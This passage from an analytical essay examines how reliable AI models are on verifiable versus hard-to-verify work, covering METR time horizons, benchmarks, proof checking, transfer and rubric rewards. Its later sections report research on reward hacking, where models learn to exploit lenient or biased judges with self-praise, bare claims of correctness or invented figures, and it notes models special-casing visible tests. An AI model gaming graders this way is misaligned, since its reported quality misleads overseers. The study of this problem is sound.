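But the evidence for a larger ratio is weak. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 63, even if the 80% horizon were exact. A ratio that kept growing would also conflict with METR's finding that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

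If a ratio of 14 is right, high reliability is further away than the 2025 figure implied. On METR's curve, the 90% horizon would be about 64 times shorter than the 50% horizon instead of 13 times. If horizons double every four months, models would take about two years, instead of 15 months, to go from 50% to 90% success at a given task length. The 27-hour horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported are also 50% figures.

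Horizons at 80% are much shorter still on AI companies' internal work. Naam compares company data with estimates of what METR's benchmark would show. For September 2026, he estimates an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

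Naam's benchmark figure is probably too high, since METR later measured about the same horizon at 50% success. When he compares the same models on both sets of tasks, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If one task in ten cannot be done, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. These points make the comparison with METR's benchmark less dramatic, but a horizon of about ten minutes still doesn't look like dependable work.

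### Easy questions, many times

The failures so far could be due to the difficulty of the tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models on questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The Google researchers had 18 models answer every question six times without tools. They used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but met the stricter standard on only 86% of families on average.

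Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because they fail a few questions repeatedly and almost never fail the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example:

| GPT-6.2 Astra's result | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97.8% |
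| Right at least once in four tries at the same question | 97.9% |
| Right on all four tries at the same question | 97.5% |
| Right on all 16 tries at a family of four questions | 92.4% |

Asking this model the same question again hardly ever changes whether it is right, but a user who slightly changes the question may find a version it always gets wrong.

Kelly and colleagues argue that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, because these models solve nearly every family of questions at least once. But a family counts as solved after only one right answer in 16 attempts at four different questions. By the researchers' count, about half of the shortfall on the stricter standard came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like a gap in ability than bad luck.

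The exam gives some support to the claim that AI has become reliable at mathematics, at least for simple problems. GPT-6.2 Astra met the 16-answer standard on 98.3% of families of mathematical and algorithmic questions, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met it on 97.5%. On questions about images, they met it on 90.2% and 69.9% respectively. The image questions also have short, definite answers, so ease of checking does not explain the difference.

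Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematical questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the image questions. Extra computing power can therefore make a model much more reliable on some tasks but not on others.

We can't infer much from these figures about how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. That makes the exam harder for models than a random selection would be. People are not perfectly reliable either. Working without calculators, they answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could answer correctly 16 times in a row.

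### Which checks are strongest

A check is strong if it rarely accepts work that lacks the property it is supposed to test. By that standard, the common automatic checks rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

| Check | What a pass shows | How bad work can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The stated theorem or property is true | The statement leaves out something important |
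| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning led to the right answer |
| Hidden tests | The program works in the cases tested | It fails in other cases, or nobody can maintain it |
| Tests the model can see or writes itself | The program works in cases the model knows about | The model special-cases the tests or repeats its own misunderstanding in them |
| AI judge without a reference answer | Another model finds the work acceptable | The work is persuasive but wrong, or both models have the same blind spot |

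The order can change with the quality of each check. A thorough set of hidden tests may be better than a careless answer key, and even prominent benchmarks have errors in their keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score only about 84%. A model trained on the same key would learn to give wrong answers to those 16.

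AI judges can also do well when they have a reference answer. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to grade their exam. Of the answers this judge marked wrong, a second model flagged only 3% as possibly right. But the questions were short and had simple answers, and the judges did not have to assess the quality of a long piece of work.

Human review is hard to place in this ranking because a human reviewer is often less consistent than a program but considers more of what matters. The maintainers in METR's study noticed problems that the tests could not detect, such as code that would be difficult to maintain. But they rejected almost a third of the human changes that their projects had previously accepted. For important software, it makes sense to use tests to catch the mistakes that people overlook and people to judge what the tests leave out.

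### What a proof guarantees

Mathematics is the best case for relying on automatic checks, because proof assistants can verify the results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

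About 45% of the 722 manuscripts (roughly 325) came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A proof assistant would reject a step that depended on a sign error, so readers of these manuscripts can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Readers of the others have to look for mistakes in the argument itself. Only three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but one day is too short to find every error.

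The manuscripts also show the difference between capability and reliability. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Only about one in eleven led to a posted solution or some progress. This is remarkable for a model working on research problems, but a mathematician who gave it one such problem should not have counted on an answer. The low success rate does not, however, make a checked proof any less certain.

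Software can benefit from the same kind of check. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. People have rarely written such proofs because they take so much work. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct.

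These proofs are much stronger evidence than tests, because a test shows only that a program works on one input, while a proof can cover every input that its statement allows. But a security property is usually only part of what people need from a program, whereas a mathematical theorem is often the whole result they wanted.

The property that a proof guarantees can be narrow. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof guarantees that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V computer chips, cannot crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size, and it does not show that the library gives the right results.

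A proof can be correct but almost useless if it proves the wrong property. Suppose a programmer wants a program to sort a list of names and asks for a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that condition. To rule this out, the programmer must also require the output to contain exactly the same names as the input.

Most programmers know the two conditions that define a correct sort, which are that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input. For a hospital's scheduling system, somebody would have to decide what makes a schedule fair to patients and safe for staff, then express it precisely enough for a proof assistant. AI can make the proof much easier to write, but people still have to check that it proves what they need.

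## How the same models perform on verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks

In late 2026, AI models were clearly better at verifiable tasks than at hard-to-verify ones. It is much less certain whether the gap was widening, because researchers have tracked progress on verifiable tasks for years but have only begun to track it on work that depends on judgment.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR needed new tasks because, by early 2026, it considered even its expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solved so many of the tasks that their results barely differed. METR had also timed people on only a few of the longest tasks, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* notes. Most of the tasks used to calculate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. The update of November 20 added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

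Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Growth from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than METR's figure, but the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, had already found tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's update shows no sign of a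 slowdown yet.

METR also tested models' judgment on tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The quality of these designs is hard to verify because an evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing worth knowing. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

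The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This can be consistent with the finding that no evaluation was useful, because a design can meet a minimum standard of competence without being one that a researcher would choose to run. If that is what METR meant, its staff still had no reason to hand this job to a model, despite the improvement.

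Models' judgment was therefore poor but improving, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on other hard-to-score tasks too. But nobody can compare a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" with a tenfold increase in hours. The tests also don't isolate the effect of checkability, because designing a good evaluation takes new ideas as well as judgment, and models have probably had far less practice at it than at programming.

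METR limits some of its other claims to checkable work. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has a similar limit.

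### A lower level or a slower rate

Judgment could lag because models started at a lower level, are improving more slowly, or both. Suppose the time horizon for judgment were one-twentieth of the 27 hours for verifiable tasks. The factor of 20 is only an example, taken from Greenblatt's estimate for a different comparison, between easily checked programming and METR's tasks. The table shows what would happen if the time horizon for judgment doubled as quickly as the one for verifiable tasks, or took twice as long to double.

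| | Verifiable tasks | Judgment, same rate | Judgment, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| After one year | 270 hours | 14 hours | 4.3 hours |
| After two years | 2,700 hours | 140 hours | 14 hours |

If judgment improved at the same rate, it would always be about 16 months behind. The difference in hours would still grow tenfold in the first year, so it would be correct to describe both a widening gap and a constant delay. If judgment improved at half the rate, it would take about 31 months to reach 27 hours, and the delay would keep growing.

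Judgment would almost have to improve more slowly than skill at checkable tasks to lag many years behind it. If the horizons for both doubled every 3.6 months, a five-year lag would require judgment's horizon to be about 100,000 times shorter. So judgment could be very poor now and still catch up soon, but probably not if it is improving much more slowly.

Researchers can measure the growth rate of models' time horizons more accurately than their length, at least on METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so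 a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with difficulty would change it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they did. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

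Comparing the growth of two skills can also mislead when they are at different stages. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. This does not explain the growth since March 2025, most of which took place above that range. But if a weaker skill passed through a similar range, its time horizon could grow tenfold with little real improvement.

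### What happened on messier tasks

The oldest direct evidence about rates of improvement comes from the study that introduced time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated METR's longer tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, a situation that changes while the model works, and the lack of a way to check the result. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, and each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. However, success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

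This suggests that models perform at different levels on tidier and messier tasks but improve at a similar rate on both. The result contradicts the idea that models improve on tidy benchmarks while stagnating elsewhere. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's result cannot show whether the trends would have stayed similar if the tasks had included work that messy.

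Transformer emphasizes that no model at the time exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks. This is a fair criticism of reading the famous graph as a forecast for ordinary jobs, but it concerns the level of performance and doesn't contradict the similar trends. Whether the pace is similar also depends on how improvement is measured. If success rose from 40% to 60% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 30% on messy ones, both would gain 20 percentage points, but the odds would rise 2.25-fold on the tidy tasks and nearly fourfold on the messy ones.

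A task's messiness also depends only partly on how hard its result is to verify. A task can involve irreversible mistakes and a changing environment and still have a result that a program can grade. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models can cope with such conditions than about whether they can judge quality without a reliable test.

### Tasks that OpenAI's employees set

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the company's models did worse on the more varied workplace tasks its employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

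A rough calculation indicates its size. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours (also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). On METR's standard curve, with the slope used earlier, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about 87% of three-hour tasks. That horizon is for the best public models, and OpenAI's agents may have had a shorter one, but even a nine-hour horizon would imply 72%.

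If the same curve applied to OpenAI's internal work, a success rate of 46% at three hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, about one-eleventh of 27 hours. At the current doubling time, models' horizons take about a year to grow that much.

But the same curve probably doesn't apply. Naam, the critic of METR's chart discussed earlier, estimated that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work was only about 12 minutes. With METR's slope, models that succeeded on 80% of 12-minute tasks would succeed on only 28% of three-hour tasks, well below the 46% that OpenAI reported. So in real work, the success rate seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Many failures on short tasks must have causes that have little to do with length, such as unclear instructions, missing access or impossible requests.

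Those causes would make the work less reliable even if the models had good judgment. An employee's request may be easy to verify once it is clear what the employee wants. OpenAI's comparison is strong evidence that METR's original suite overstates how dependable models are in an office, but weaker evidence that this is because office work is harder to verify.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Unlike the 2025 result on messy tasks, this is evidence of slower improvement on real work, and it comes from much newer models.

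Four months is a short period, however, and Naam compared the internal horizon with forecasts and with estimates he derived from Epoch's index of AI capabilities, not with METR's own tests of the same models. The internal tasks may also have changed. For example, employees may have kept the hardest two-hour jobs for themselves in June, then trusted the models enough to delegate them by October. The success rate on two-hour jobs could then stay flat even if the models had become much better at every one of them. To measure how much the models improved, OpenAI would have to give its new models the tasks it assigned in June.

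### Where progress has accelerated

If training against automatic checkers drives AI progress, checkable tasks should have seen faster progress once companies began to rely on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found such an acceleration in three of four measures: METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

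Epoch fitted eight types of curve to the early data on each measure and tested how well each predicted later results. One was a straight line, which would mean constant progress (for time horizons, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line meant exponential growth). On the three measures that accelerated, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

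The three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch reasonably warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to verify, but the study includes no measure of such tasks, so it cannot show that progress on them failed to accelerate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, complicates the case that AI improves fastest where its work can be checked. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code and a program scores its accuracy, yet Epoch found no acceleration in their progress. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, automatic scoring was not enough to speed up progress, and developers also had to train models on similar tasks. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models,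 so it could easily have missed a change.

The timing of the acceleration does not prove that reinforcement learning caused it either. Over the same few months, companies also gave models more computing power for each problem and had them write out their reasoning. Those changes could help with hard-to-verify tasks too, but few benchmarks cover such tasks over a long enough period to tell.

### Twenty-five properties and almost no pattern

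A more direct test is to compare tasks within one benchmark to see whether models do better on those that are easier to check. Snodin tried this in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, the 2026 study that found almost no signal. He placed GPT-5.4 inside each of METR's task environments and had it rate the task on about 25 properties, mostly with yes-or-no answers. Several properties were about checking, including whether a model could check its exact score without limit, whether it could at least measure a good proxy, and whether it got useful error messages as it worked.

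Snodin then needed a measure of how difficult each task was for AI, apart from its length. He took the difference between a model's actual success rate and the rate its time-horizon curve predicted:

residual = actual success rate − predicted success rate

If the curve predicted 60% success on a two-hour task and the model succeeded 90% of the time, the residual was +0.3, meaning the task was easier for AI than its length suggested. He averaged the residuals across four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and checked whether any task property was associated with higher or lower residuals.

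Before running the full analysis, Snodin named the three task properties he considered most promising. One was that a model could check its progress with little effort and needed no new ideas, which is Greenblatt's category without the requirement that the task be software engineering. The effects of all three were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what he expected. Among the wider set of properties, the only significant result in the expected direction was for tasks that a model could solve by combining approaches it already knew. That result was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures.

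Snodin was right to be strict about significance. Testing 25 independent properties at the usual 5% threshold would give a 72% chance of finding at least one false pattern. He therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence when someone tests many hypotheses. The correction also makes real but modest effects harder to detect, especially when a benchmark has few tasks.

The larger problem is that every task in the analysis had an automatic grader, so the benchmark contained none of the hard-to-verify work on which verification should matter most. Suppose models succeeded on 80% of tasks that a program could grade and 40% of tasks that only an expert could judge. A benchmark with only the first kind of task could not detect that difference.

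The tasks differed in whether the model could see its score while it worked, so the null result is some evidence against the idea that checks during use explain most of AI's advantage in software. It is much weaker evidence about the role of checks during training, because developers could have used an automatic grader to train models on similar tasks even where the model couldn't see the grader during the test.

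The measure of difficulty could also have concealed an effect, because a lack of feedback can slow people down too. If a programmer without tests takes twice as long to finish a job, METR records it as a longer task, for which the curve already predicts a lower success rate. The residual then shows only how much more the lack of feedback hurts models than people. Snodin raises other possible causes, including imprecise ratings by GPT-5.4 and the zero scores that METR gives models that cheat, even on tasks they might have solved without cheating.

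Snodin mentions that agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on METR's Time Horizon 1.1. METR suggested that the reason might be MirrorCode's precise, checkable specifications, or that AI companies already train on similar tasks. The difference between the two benchmarks is easier to see than any difference within METR's suite, but just as hard to explain. Snodin still thinks AI's abilities are uneven even within software, and he took his result as moderate evidence that simple, objective properties of tasks cannot describe the pattern well.

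### The tasks that evaluators leave out

The tasks missing from Snodin's analysis are missing from most other benchmarks too. Rowan Huang, a contributor to METR's November update, argues that evaluations undersample fuzzy, hard-to-evaluate tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly argues that benchmarks favor tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Evaluators have a practical reason to prefer such tasks, since a program can grade thousands of attempts while an expert may need an hour to grade one.

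Undersampling hard-to-verify tasks can distort both the measured level of performance and its rate of growth. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of verifiable tasks and 30% of hard-to-verify ones. If 90% of a benchmark is verifiable, the model scores 75%. If only 30% of a real job is verifiable, it succeeds on 45% of the job. Suppose a new model then succeeds on 95% of verifiable tasks but still only 30% of hard-to-verify ones. The benchmark score rises by 13.5 percentage points, but success on the job rises by only 4.5. If success on both kinds of task rose by 15 points, the benchmark would still overstate success on the job, but it would measure the improvement correctly.

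A sample of tasks from real work can still be biased, sometimes in ways that make AI look worse than it is. METR found in an experiment that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down. When it repeated the experiment, some programmers refused to take part or withheld particular jobs because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. The remaining jobs were those on which AI helped less, so METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured.

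Matt Putz, another contributor to METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that human grading takes so much time. Suppose experts would accept 20% of one model's research proposals and 30% of its successor's, a substantial improvement. A study would need about 290 proposals from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. If an expert needed an hour to judge each proposal, the grading would take about 14 weeks of full-time work, and AI companies might well have released newer models by then.

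## Can reinforcement learning reach hard-to-verify work?

Reinforcement learning could improve a model's work on tasks that no program can check. Training on checkable tasks might also improve the model's judgment, which researchers call transfer. Developers might instead replace the missing checker with a written rubric, a trained grader or the eventual outcome of a forecast. Both approaches have produced gains since 2025, but transfer from mathematics to open-ended conversation is partial, and models often learn to exploit substitute checkers.

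### Transfer between checkable tasks

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 kinds of puzzle that a program can generate and mark. They used GRPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters on one category at a time, then tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its score in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Even training on games, where the model made little progress, raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. But training on either algebra or games lowered its score on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, by just over 2 points from 6.5%.

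The size of the effect depended on the model. After training on the library's mathematical puzzles, a Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of learning from the same mathematics problems. One copy of a 14-billion-parameter model learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind:

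| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, false statements) | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

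Imitation made the model much worse at tasks unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning made it somewhat better. These are averages, and the results varied widely between benchmarks. About two thirds of the gain on other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

Both studies are good evidence that reinforcement learning on one kind of checkable task helps with others. They can't show whether it helps with judgment, because every test had answers that a program could mark. The same limit applies to an earlier result about training on easy questions and testing on hard ones. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024) reported that models trained on third-grade science questions did almost as well on college questions as models trained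 on college questions. That is encouraging for work where right answers exist but cost too much to collect, though it is less relevant where experts disagree about what a right answer would be.

### From mathematics to conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative transfer experiment, because it included open-ended tests and varied the training problems separately from the reward. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies received a reward when a program confirmed that their final answer was correct. Others received a score from a reward model, which had learned from people's choices between pairs of replies and had no access to reference answers.

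| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The conversation scores measure how often another model rated the trained model's replies above a fixed opponent's. Training on mathematics with an answer checker produced 45% of the best available gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer, but more checkable training did not close the rest of the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many fields, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. This result counts against the hope Amodei expressed to Patel, that training on a broad enough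 collection of tasks will generalize to everything else.

In the opposite direction, training on conversation improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, although training with the answer checker led to slightly higher scores on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%).

These results may overstate how well training transfers to tasks that require judgment. The base model had not yet learned to converse, so part of its improvement may have come from simply learning to answer a user's question. A reader can also assess a chat reply within a minute, so conversation is only mildly hard to verify. Nobody has run a similar experiment on choosing research directions.

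Anthropic has found that trained conduct also carries over unevenly to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on what the training teaches, and a developer who tests only situations like those in training could easily overestimate how well the conduct carries over.

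### How a rubric becomes a reward

If transfer isn't enough, developers can reward open-ended work directly. The most common method uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied it to medicine and science as follows:

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet.
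2. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.
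6. GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, just as it does with an automatic checker.

In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten. This version did best overall. Its relative gains over a judge with no rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

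Another of their experiments tested how much the reference answer helps. On HealthBench questions, a model scored 23.9% after training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Giving the judge only a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%, and a rubric based on one raised it to 35.9%. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a similar score, 34.8%. The method therefore works best when an expert can already write a good answer, even if no program can recognize one, but for a new research question there may be no such expert.

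### A strategy memo

A model could earn a high reward without giving better advice. Suppose a bicycle maker asks whether to start selling in Germany next year. Its only frame supplier can't increase output for two years, so every bicycle it sold in Germany would be one fewer for its existing customers.

Memo A is short. It points out the shortage of frames, recommends waiting, and adds that finding a second supplier would change the advice. Memo B recommends starting at once. It offers three alternatives with invented costs, a long list of generic risks, a timeline, and a promise to reconsider if demand falls, but it never mentions frames. The table scores both memos with Gunjal and colleagues' weights:

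| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B, lenient judge | Memo B, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a clear course of action | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares three alternatives with realistic costs | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Lists five risks and a response to each | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says what would change the recommendation | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a timeline | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
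| Avoids unsupported claims | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.60** | **1.00** | **0.63** |

A lenient judge accepts the invented costs and gives Memo B full marks. A strict judge rejects them, but Memo B still scores slightly higher because the rubric gives points for features any memo could include. Training would therefore teach the model to write memos like B.

The company could try to fix this by adding an essential criterion for noticing the shortage of frames. Memo A would then score 0.68 and Memo B 0.51 with the strict judge, but the lenient judge would still give Memo B 0.81, so the company would need both a better rubric and a better judge. Whoever wrote the new criterion would also have to know beforehand the most important thing the memo should say.

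### When models learn to please the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found both problems in training runs on medical and science questions. They compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

With GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used, rewards kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. Among the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

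A stronger judge reduced the share in medicine to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, but it couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

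The panel consists of models, which may share blind spots, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a rising rubric score shows better judgment.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge so that they knew exactly what a model could exploit. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, a particular format, or phrases of blessing or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight training runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It found a bias sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers. Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training with an ordinary judge, and 36.1% after training with a judge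 that rewarded self-praise.

Models find similar tricks without any planted bias. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge gave high marks to answers that simply claimed to be correct. Their average score was 0.83, but fell to 0.42 when a stricter judge regraded them. High scores also weaken the training signal. At one stage, all eight of the model's answers received full marks on 41% of questions, so the model could learn nothing from the rubric on those questions.

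### Changing the rubric during training

Researchers have tried several fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubric criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model trains against a slightly different rubric each time.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria one at a time. Its judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares pairs of answers instead of giving each a mark. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of the other answers it beats, so an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71. Pairwise comparison prevents every answer from receiving full marks, because the judge must always choose a winner.

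When the researchers trained a story-writing model on only one criterion, such as a coherent plot, its score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. So they introduced a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. Progress continued beyond 1,000 steps with this changing rubric, compared with a few hundred at most with a fixed one.

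Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve work that depends on taste, because the method used no human ratings or stronger teacher during training. But the 4-billion-parameter model started out weak. It beat a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, which had not received this training, 1.8% of the time before training and only 27.9% afterward. People had also written the criteria, which is easier for short stories than for a research program whose value may take years to emerge.

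### Grading proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so a program could not grade them by comparing a final number with an answer key. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, described such proofs as hard to verify because they are pages long and take experts hours to grade. OpenAI did not publish its method.

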